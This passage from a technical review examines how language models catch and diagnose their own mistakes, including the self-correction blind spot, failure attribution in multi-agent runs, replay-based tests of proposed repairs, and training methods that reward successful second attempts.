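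Within BBEH, self-correction tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). The researchers had two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each task on both qualities. These ratings are a rough measure, but the pattern agrees with the SAT results.

This kind of check doesn't distinguish a slip from a wrong method, because a failed clause shows that the answer is wrong but not what was wrong with the search.

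### Errors that models miss in their own output

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by giving models the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's error but not the same error in its own reply.

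The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 in trivial questions, 1,313 that GPT-4.1 planted in solutions to school mathematics problems, and 448 that language models had really made in harder mathematics. Tsui measured the gap between the two positions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer after 60% of the user's errors and 21% of the errors in its own replies, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. This figure is a relative gap, not the share of their own errors that models miss. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own replies.

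Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off rose from under 5% to 79%. The models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But every reply in the benchmark contained an error, so it did not measure how often "Wait" might lead a model to abandon a right answer. Much like the mother's "You what?" in Corder's example, "Wait" prompts another attempt without revealing what was wrong.

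The effect looks much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Showing a model its own work as if somebody else had written it is easy to try, but it probably won't uncover most of the model's mistakes.

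Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical response contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two collections produced by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. This supports Tsui's explanation, although the examples also taught the model other reasoning habits.

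Tsui also examined the internal states of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average difference between the states in the two versions gave a direction associated with whether the error was in the user's text or the model's own. Shifting the states along this direction, towards the pattern for a user's text, made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely moved the states in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

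*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" partway through a problem. The largest contributions came from internal features that make the model more likely to write words associated with backtracking. Similar features were active when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model. The model may therefore write "Wait" and start a check without first detecting a particular error.

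*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation of the blind spot, but its proof about "Wait" reverses an inequality without justification. Its formula also implies that any word with a measurable effect would remove the blind spot, whereas Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait".

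### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li proposed that stronger models make fewer errors but "deeper" ones, in how they set up or reason through a problem, while weaker models make more calculation errors that are easy to fix. If so, self-correction would become less useful as models improve, and more of their remaining failures might be method errors. The evidence comes from 500 of the more complex problems in a set of school mathematics questions:

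| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Fixed when asked to check | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Fixed after the model had guessed the faulty step | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed within three rounds of checking | 20% | 68% | 61% |

The comparison behind the paper's "paradox" is weak. DeepSeek fixed five of 30 solutions (17%), and the 95% confidence interval for that rate, 6% to 35%, overlaps the intervals for the other two models. If DeepSeek's true rate were the same as GPT-3.5's, it would fix five or fewer about 15% of the time.

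The results after three rounds are stronger, since the intervals for DeepSeek and the other models don't overlap. DeepSeek's errors seemed more persistent, but that doesn't show that the method was wrong, because slips can recur too. The models also failed on different problems. If a model gets 94% right, a larger share of its failures may come from ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys, where more checking wouldn't help.

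Li used the models' own classifications to show that the errors were deeper. DeepSeek attributed 44% of its errors to setting up or interpreting the problem, 33% to logic and 22% to calculation. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation. Using these labels as evidence assumes that models can judge their own mistakes, which is the ability in question, and Li acknowledges that nobody checked the labels against human judgements. DeepSeek's percentages also can't be shares of all 30 errors, though they would fit four, three and two errors out of nine, or a multiple of those numbers.

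Li also reports that hints about an error's location hurt every model, but in the results DeepSeek fixed more errors with a hint than without one. The hints were the models' own guesses about where they had gone wrong. That may explain why hints hurt the other two models even though the true locations helped in Tyen and colleagues' experiment.

Results from newer models only partly support Li's hypothesis. Gemini Pro was the most accurate of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested. On the open-answer BBEH tasks, it fixed a smaller share of its errors than any other model, as the hypothesis predicts. But it fixed all of its errors on SAT, and on the multiple-choice BBEH tasks it fixed a larger share than three of the other four models. Whether a strong model's remaining errors are hard to correct seems to depend heavily on the task.

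### Naming the cause

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, tested several parts of diagnosis separately. Models read mathematical solutions supplied by the researchers and had to judge whether each was correct, find the first wrong step, classify the error and suggest a repair. Four of the stronger models scored as follows:

| Model | Judging right or wrong | First wrong step | Type of error | Reason for the repair | Repair overall |
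|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 51% | 43% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 50% | 43% | 73% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49% | 54% | 67% | 70% | 32% |

A model could name the type of error without finding the right step, as Gemini and DeepSeek must sometimes have done. A model that solved problems well could also be poor at diagnosing errors. GPT-5.2 scored 99% to 100% on two well-known sets of mathematics problems, but it did no better than chance at judging whether these solutions were right.

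That contrast is large enough to be a reason to doubt the benchmark itself. GPT-4o, an older model, labeled the first wrong step and the type of error, so some of the "mistakes" may be cases where a stronger model disagreed with GPT-4o. The repair scores also look odd. For nine of the eleven models tested, the overall score is almost exactly 45% of the score for the reason, which would happen if the parts of the score about what to do next had contributed almost nothing. Kuang and colleagues conclude that models can explain why a change is needed but can't turn the explanation into a useful next step. The scoring may also have rejected reasonable next steps because they didn't match the reference. The researchers set up an AI agent to generate the solutions, so the results don't measure how well models diagnose their own errors.

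The best evidence on how models explain their own errors is a small case study, Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Contrary to stereotype, the youngest writer's answer was the most formal. After each attempt, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model why it had made its choices.

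DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Its explanations used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 sessions, and it opened 108 of them by thanking the user. When the models had no background information about the texts, it also had the lowest accuracy (23%, when guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%). Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and used "stereotype" or a related word in 18 of 96 sessions.

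A model that makes more mistakes has more to criticise, which could explain part of the difference. But GPT-4o was right only 25% of the time and used those words in two of 114 sessions, so self-criticism may reflect a model's style more than its judgement. The study used only three texts, and counting a word doesn't establish whether an explanation was right. DeepSeek may well have identified the real cause, since stereotypes would lead to these errors. Each session started afresh, so the model had no chance to apply its explanation to another attempt.

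A comparison with people comes closer to testing whether reflection helps. In *TEC*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) recorded 46 people searching the web for answers to 58 factual questions. After a wrong answer, participants watched a replay of their browsing, chose a diagnosis and a plan, and tried again. Their plans often fitted their diagnoses. For instance, when they blamed the answer's format, they planned to correct the format 57% of the time.

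Several model-based systems attempted the same questions and also wrote reflections between attempts. The best, a GPT-4o-mini agent that could search and open pages, answered 58.6% of questions correctly on the first attempt, slightly more than the 56.6% people managed. But within five attempts it got right only 50.0% of the questions it had first missed, compared with 74.5% for people. After failures, people's searches moved further in meaning from the original question, while the models mostly reworded their searches.

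For example, one question was who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". A participant answered Gertrude Niesen, decided they had misread the question, searched further and found Tamara Drasin, who sang it on Broadway in 1933. One model-based system retrieved a text that mentioned "Tamara", but it alternated between her and Niesen and never produced the surname.

The gap is suggestive, but its cause is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, both far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the agent's 50.0% is 12 of 24 questions. They did not score the models' diagnoses, so the models may have diagnosed their errors badly, or diagnosed them well and then searched badly. It is also uncertain whether people's reflections caused their recoveries. The number of attempts people needed was consistent with a roughly constant chance of success on each attempt, which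 persistence alone could produce. People could still have been learning, because the questions left after each round were probably harder.

### Whether a model has special access to its own errors

A model might have more information about its mistakes than anyone reading the trace, because it can draw on the internal states computed for earlier tokens. These states can contain information that never appears in the text. Jobanputra and colleagues' models, for instance, represented the sign of an answer internally even as they left out the minus sign. A different model reading the same trace would not have those states.

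Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) show in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* that a model's internal information can help detect errors. They replaced one type of component in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a trained substitute that does approximately the same job using a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For each reasoning step, they drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using the graph's properties, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

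The test measured how often the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. The method reached 92.5% on arithmetic, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative, which used the model's output scores. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 70.2% and 62.6%.

The signs of error did not carry over well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57.0% on the school problems, and one trained on the school problems did worse than guessing on logical expressions. When set to catch 95% of wrong steps in the school problems, the method also flagged about 80% of the right steps. The researchers describe it as a research tool that requires too much computation for routine checking.

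In one case the researchers corrected an error as well as detecting it. The model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), which is 147. It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105. The graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point. The researchers reran the model up to the error and set that feature to zero. This time the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, multiplied by 7 and reached 147. The researchers fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

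Changing the feature changed the result, which is better evidence of a cause than a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model had a wrong method. A slip seems more likely, because just before the error the model had written that it needed to follow the order of operations. One could test this by checking whether the same feature became active too early in other expressions with nested brackets. Making this fix permanent would presumably interfere with problems that require multiplication.

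These experiments show that researchers can extract information about errors from inside a model, but they don't show that the model can report it. Tsui's results even suggest that models may be at a disadvantage with their own mistakes, since those without reasoning training did worse when an error appeared in their own replies. However, the main experiment used planted errors, so the models had no earlier reasoning of their own to draw on.

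A direct test of whether models have special access to their own faults would use two models of similar ability, A and B. Each would read failed traces from both models and write its proposed rule behind the errors as a short program, so that A couldn't predict its own next answer simply by solving the problem. The experimenters would run the programs on new questions and compare the results with A's and B's actual answers. If each model's programs predicted its own errors better than the other model's programs did, each would seem to have some special access to its own faults. If one model's programs did better on both sets of errors, that model would just be better at diagnosis. Experimenters could also replay the failed run, acting on each model's diagnosis, and see whose advice repaired it more often.

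## Checking a diagnosis by replaying the failed run

A diagnosis of a failed run implies that the run would have succeeded if the named step had gone differently. Replay tests this by restoring the run to an earlier state, changing one thing and letting it continue. Most tests of diagnosis have instead checked whether a model names the same step as a human annotator.

### Why agreement with a label is weak evidence

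In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the task of identifying which agent caused a failure, and at which step, when several language-model agents work together. Much later work has followed this task. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 such systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they treat the earliest as the cause.

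This definition describes an experiment, but the annotators judged its result by reading the logs. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the work and marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, then settled those cases by discussion. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2%.

Scores like these can be low because the diagnoses are bad or because the labels are debatable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts labelling independently reached an agreement of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A run may also have several valid repair points. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step could rescue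 the run, but with a single label, only one counts as the correct diagnosis. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows for several failure-inducing steps in each run.

A rule that ignores what happened in the run can even score well against the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. On three sets of failures, always naming the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tried. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, often by handing the customer over to a human. No single action had ruined such a run, so by convention the label marked the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 contained an action after which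 the task could no longer succeed. On failures with such an action, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

The convention also made Mistral-Small-24B look worse at diagnosis than it was. Once the prompt explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, the share of labels it matched rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

Canale and Soulis cite the 67% to 96% range as if it applied to existing test sets in general, but it comes from these three sets, where giving up was common. Always naming the last step scores only 12% on the hand-built systems in Who&When. For its automatically generated systems, the best such rule is to always name the first step, which scores 16%.

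### What failed, where, and what to change

A label for the decisive step also doesn't show what went wrong there or which part of the system needs fixing. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) checked the two separately for an agent that answers research questions about companies. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed 20 of 27 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the failures, as did four other models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that didn't see its conclusions.

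Sonnet 5 named the same fault as another model in 75 of 80 comparisons, but placed it within five events of the other model's choice in only 45. The other models agreed with each other on location somewhat more often, placing the fault within five events of each other in 84 of 120 comparisons.

The researchers and the four other models agreed little about what to fix. The researchers assigned each failure to the part of the system whose owner would have to make the change. By that rule, 13 failures belonged to the agent's instructions, three to its tools and four to its model. The other models, which did not have the rule, named the agent's model in 66 of 80 answers and the instructions in one. They apparently identified what had made the mistake, while the researchers wanted to know whose change would prevent it. A second reader who had the rule agreed with the researchers in all eight cases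 that required choosing between the instructions and the agent's model.

Several models can agree on a fault and still be wrong about what correcting it would achieve. On one question about a company's earnings, Sonnet 5 wrote that correcting a single decision would fix every later figure, but another run of the same question made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks. The researchers caught this overstatement because they happened to have the other run, whereas a replay produces such a comparison deliberately.

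### How ReplayRCA scores a repair

Canale and Soulis's test uses a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. The simulation always responds the same way to the same actions. At the end of a run, a program checks the result, including every refund to the cent.

A diagnosing model reads a complete failed run, knowing that it failed but not why. It then has to name one step and one replacement action. The test proceeds as follows:

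1. A program restores the state just before the chosen step by re-executing all the earlier actions. It confirms that every response matches the recorded one exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement in place of the agent's own action.
3. The agent that originally failed sees the result and continues alone. The program repeats this continuation five times, since the agent's choices vary.
4. From the same restored state, the program carries out the agent's original action and again lets it continue five times.
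5. It subtracts the second success rate from the first.

For a chosen step with original action a and replacement a′, the score is

causal repair = (successes after a′) / 5 − (successes after a) / 5

The researchers express this in percentage points. The second term is the replayed-original control. An agent restarted halfway through a task sometimes succeeds by itself, and the control keeps the diagnosis from getting credit for that. The diagnosing model can't use the replacement action to send the agent advice, because the program removes or shortens any free text in it.

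In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the refunds correctly but sent an email that was missing required information. Four of the 13 diagnosing models gave these results:

| Diagnosing model | Step | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
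| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

Gemini changed a refund that had been right and made the outcome worse. In the control, the agent repeated its original refund at step 42, then had to write the email again, and it succeeded in three of five runs. The original failure therefore looks more like an occasional slip than a fixed wrong method, though five runs are very few.

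Scores for a single failure are noisy. Fable's +60 comes from ten continuations, of which three succeeded, all three after the replacement. If the replacement had made no difference, all three successes would still come after it by chance about 8% of the time (10 of the 120 possible arrangements). Averages over many failures are more reliable.

### What the repairs showed

The main test used 62 recurring failures by three fairly small models. A failure qualified only if the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts. In addition, the agent could succeed in at most one of five continuations in which the program replayed the agent's original action at the first irreversible step. These conditions exclude most one-off slips, but they don't separate wrong methods from slips that recur.

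Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair of the 13 diagnosing models, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. When Haiku used that setting, its score rose to +47.4.

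The control made a large difference to the scores. Replaying an agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, without any diagnosis, led to success 27.7% of the time. Many of those steps probably came before the agent had done anything irreversible, so it had another chance to get the task right. With the control's success rate subtracted, a randomly chosen step scored −0.6.

Rerunning the whole task from the start makes it even harder to tell a repair from luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In another case, a system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. On a rerun, it answered 30% but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns instead of the required observations. The checker accepted the answer although the original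 fault, the missing evidence, remained.

Luan and colleagues also tried resuming failed runs from a step that showed symptoms of trouble, with instructions matched to those symptoms. This repaired 20.15% of 536 failures, compared with 3.73% when they intervened at a random step and 1.31% at the last one. Up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90%. The choice of step and the instructions changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment also lacked a control that replayed the original action at the same step.

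In ReplayRCA, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1, when the researchers forced it to intervene at the last step, so naming that step was not an easy way to score well. But when models chose the last step themselves, their repairs succeeded 90% of the time. These runs tended to be missing a single action at the end.

Agreement between models was still some guide to where to intervene. Repairs at the step that most other models had chosen averaged +48.1, compared with +30.5 elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often but came only eighth for repair. The repair ranking is unstable, though, which weakens that contrast. When the researchers split the failures randomly into halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.47.

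A model that supplies the correct email has shown that it can do the remaining work, but it may not know why the agent wrote the wrong one. *BenchTrace* (2026) examined whether agents that reflected accurately on a failure were more likely to avoid it in a later test. Agents that had detected the failure, found the step and identified the cause were significantly more likely to avoid it. Agents that had found the step but not the right cause were less likely to avoid it. These are associations, but they suggest that knowing where a run failed is a poor basis for a lesson without knowing why.

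### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs step by step without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or, once per run, substitute another action. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

Of the four supervisors that had also diagnosed the same 62 failures after they happened, only GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly better at explaining failures than preventing them. It scored +45.2 as a diagnostician and +30.6 as a supervisor, a difference of 14.5 points (95% interval 5 to 23). For the other three, the supervision score differed from the diagnosis score by between −4.2 and +3.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

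Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and only three of the successful ones, so the problem may have been how it intervened. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors, and it usually acted earlier than they did. An agent that looks up the right document early can still make its original mistake later. After a run had ended, Sol could place its correction where the mistake had occurred.

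A supervisor's score also depends on how it affects runs that are going well. Supervisors raised false alarms on between one and eight of the 25 successful runs, which did almost no damage, but the researchers still deducted five points for each intervention. With that deduction, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored +29.1 over all 87 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, scored +27.5. The difference was not significant.

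### Choosing a step again or changing part of the system

ReplayRCA needs somebody to propose a better action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that can work without a proposed action. The method restores the state before a step, then has the same model choose that step again and continue from there. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of the bad outcome with the original run.

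Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to refund it and issues the refund, but the refund is a mistake. If the agent makes this bad decision half the time, having it decide again lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%. Repeating the harmless lookup also lowers it to 50%, because the agent then has to decide again too. Repeating only the last step, issuing the refund, changes nothing if the agent always carries out what it has decided. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision to refund.

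The method is better suited to unstable decisions than to consistent use of a wrong rule. A one-off slip should show a large effect, but an agent that follows the same wrong rule every time will keep making the same choice, so no step will show an effect. Shah's software also allows forcing a different action or swapping in another model, either of which might expose a stable fault. So far, he has validated the method only on small artificial processes whose causes he knew in advance.

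Changing whole parts of the system can help show which one needs fixing. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service software for a food-delivery business. After language-model reviewers confirm that a conversation went wrong, the software replays it where feasible, varying the model, the written instructions and the tools separately. A fault in the model leads to further training, while other faults lead to new instructions, a repaired tool or a correction to the reviewing process. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the case keeps the verdict "multi-cause" or "unknown".

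Allowing "unknown" is sensible because more than one change may prevent the same failure. If an instruction is ambiguous, either a clearer instruction or a stronger model that guesses the intended meaning might work. Replay could show that both changes help, but someone would still need a rule, like the one in the finance study, to choose between them.

Jiang and colleagues also require a corrected action to use only information the agent had when it made the mistake. ReplayRCA doesn't require this, so its diagnosing models can use facts that appear later in the run. The stricter rule matters when the correction is meant to teach the agent, because an agent can't learn to act on information it doesn't have. Over five rounds of updates, the share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The entire process produced that improvement, so it doesn't measure how accurate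 the diagnoses were.

In the finance study, Galeone and colleagues wanted their agent to combine several questions about a document into one request. Putting this advice in a tool's description reduced costs by 0.4%, while putting it in the main instructions reduced them by 16%. They concluded that which part of the system received the advice mattered more than the wording. But the cost of two identical runs had already differed by as much as 17%, so one run of each version can't rule out normal variation as the cause.

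### Limits of replay

A replay is informative only if the restored state matches the original in the ways that affect the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states in a simulation where tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, all 24 matched the original runs.

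All the copies had the same omission, so their agreement did not prove that the restoration was accurate. The differences did not change any final verdict in this test, but the test used a fixed sequence of correct actions and no language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how often an unchanged replay agrees with the original run. They found no such measurement in the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

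Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original outputs, database changes and verdict. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were in the text of login tokens, and they usually left the final database and verdict unchanged.

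In one case, though, two restored versions passed every check but still differed in hidden ways. The same password reset request gave the same visible response in both but stored different data. Matching outputs may therefore be enough to reproduce a past failure but not to test what happens next. ReplayRCA largely avoids this problem because its tools contain no randomness. On the live web, outside sites can also change. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered during the original run.

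Steps can also interact. Shah tested a process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. Repeating the first step also repeats the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Repeating the second alone lowers it only to 30%. The two reductions, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, although the total reduction to explain is only 0.91.

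The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this double counting. It averages a step's effect over every order in which one could fix the steps at their original choices. If the other step is free to vary, fixing one step raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30. If the other step is already fixed, it raises the rate from 0.30 to 1. Each step therefore receives

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

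Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 by simulation. The calculation soon becomes impractical with more steps, because 10 steps have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. His software samples the possible orders instead.

If a run contains several mistakes that are each enough to cause failure, correcting one of them will not make it succeed. In ReplayRCA, 13 failed runs broke at least three kinds of requirement, and their average repair was only +13.4 points. Five of the 62 failed runs were never repaired by any model. A low score can therefore mean that the diagnosis was correct but incomplete.

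Even without these complications, replay takes a lot of computing. Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations, and their whole project used 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens. Suitable failures also become harder to find as agents improve. Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent than most in their study, made 210 first attempts at late-delivery tasks and produced only three recurring failures, none of which was stable enough to keep.

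Some tasks can't be rerun. Nobody can unsend an email to a real customer, and repeating a payment may do further harm. Shah uses simulated tools instead of real ones with side effects. This makes replay safe, but the diagnosis then depends on how closely the simulation matches the system where the failure occurred.

### A rescued run does not reveal a faulty procedure

Suppose three solvers all get 53 − 27 = 34 by taking 3 from 7 in the units column. The first always takes the smaller digit from the larger. The second knows how to borrow but makes this slip every time it meets this particular sum. The third slipped once. A replay goes back to the start and replaces the first step with the correct one, rewriting 53 as 4 tens and 13 units. The tests would give these answers:

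| Solver | Correct first step supplied | Original step replayed | Solver chooses again | New problem, 81 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | 26 | 34 | 34 | 57 |
| Recurring slip | 26 | 34 | 34 | 43 |
| One-off slip | 26 | 34 | 26 | 43 |

The repair works equally well for all three, so each would have a causal repair of +100. Letting the solver choose again identifies the one-off slip, but only the new problem separates the wrong rule from the recurring slip. Real cases would be less clear, because the same slip might also occur in 81 − 38.

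The same uncertainty applies when an agent recovers after a replay makes it read the refund policy. Its usual procedure may leave out checking the policy, or it may normally check and have overlooked it in this task. The replay shows that reading the policy at that point can make this run succeed. To find out whether the procedure is faulty, the experimenters would need to give the agent new tasks where the policy also matters, without prompting it to read the policy.

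Besides repairing individual runs, the finance study tested general changes on new questions. An automated system had detected that the agent often found the right figures but misread an ambiguous term, for example by using gross interest where net was intended. The system added rules about such terms to the instructions. On the 18 questions used to develop the changes, the pass rate rose by 14 percentage points. On nine questions about other companies, it rose by only 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

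Some of the original gain may have been random variation. Galeone and colleagues had seen the unchanged agent's pass rate vary by 12 points over seven identical runs. Two later versions, which each added one instruction to the new rules, also scored well below the version with the 14-point gain. The small result on new questions could therefore mean that the rules were too narrow, that they had helped less than they first appeared to, or both.

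## Training models to learn from their own failures

The finance study put its new rules in the agent's instructions. Training instead puts a correction in the model's weights. What the model learns depends largely on what the training rewards. A model can earn a reward for succeeding on a second attempt without understanding why the first one failed.

### Examples of errors with corrections

In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, which followed their work on wrong internal plans, Ye and colleagues studied how a model could learn to correct its mistakes. Their small model solved 78% of a set of artificial school mathematics problems. A typical error was to start computing a quantity before its inputs were known. The model's internal states often showed signs of such an error just after it happened, so the researchers trained a detector and let the model go back a step and try again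 whenever the detector found an error. With a detector that was 99% accurate, the score rose only to 80%. A perfect detector would have added 7 points, about a third of the 22 points the model had missed, so most of the errors probably did not come from unlucky token choices.

Putting errors into the training data worked much better. The researchers rewrote the solutions to sometimes include the start of a wrong step, then a marker meaning "go back", then the right step. Models trained from scratch on these solutions solved 90.6% of the problems when the probability of inserting an error was 0.1, and 94.8% when it was 0.5.

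At temperature 0, even the model trained with the higher error rate almost never needed to go back, despite the many errors in its training data. It seems to have learned which steps were ready to compute, more than how to recover after choosing a bad one.

Timing mattered too. A model trained first on error-free solutions and then fine-tuned on the corrected errors, by adjusting only a small set of added weights, reached at most 83%. Fake mistakes were nearly as useful as real ones. The cruder of two ways to generate them raised the score to 91%, and the more careful one to 87%.

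The model doesn't have to diagnose its errors in this training, because the correction always comes immediately after the error. The training also covers only one kind of error in one artificial setting. A wrong borrowing rule would be harder to correct this way, since every step looks right to a solver that has learned the rule.

### Rewarding the second attempt

Reinforcement learning does not need anyone to write the corrections. The model makes several attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Most of the studies here use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage:

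advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three of ten attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65. If all ten fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The same advantage applies to every token of an attempt, so when a 40-step run goes wrong at step 30, training also discourages the 29 sound steps before it.

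Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses failures without training the model. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection, and a program puts it in the context for the next attempt. Small models may benefit little from this. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tried it with Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model solved 12.1% of the puzzles within three attempts, compared with 12.9% without reflections.

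SCoRe, a 2024 method by Kumar and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own answers on a second try. It added a bonus for improving between the two tries. Without this bonus, a model can learn to give its best answer first and repeat it on the second try.

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) train a model to reflect on its failures. When the model fails a task, it writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again with the explanation in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, the researchers use GRPO to reward only the tokens of the reflection, not the answer, because they want the model to become better at reflecting in general.

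In Countdown, one of the tasks, the model must write an equation that uses each given number once and reaches a target. With 4, 73, 4 and 23 and a target of 76, one solution is 4 × (4 × 23 − 73). Training raised Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate on the first attempt from 31.7% to 41.6%, and within two attempts from 38.0% to 50.3%. After training, the second attempt solved about 15% of the problems the model had failed on the first, up from 9% before. Neither main results table includes a second attempt without a reflection, so some of these successes may have come from retrying alone.

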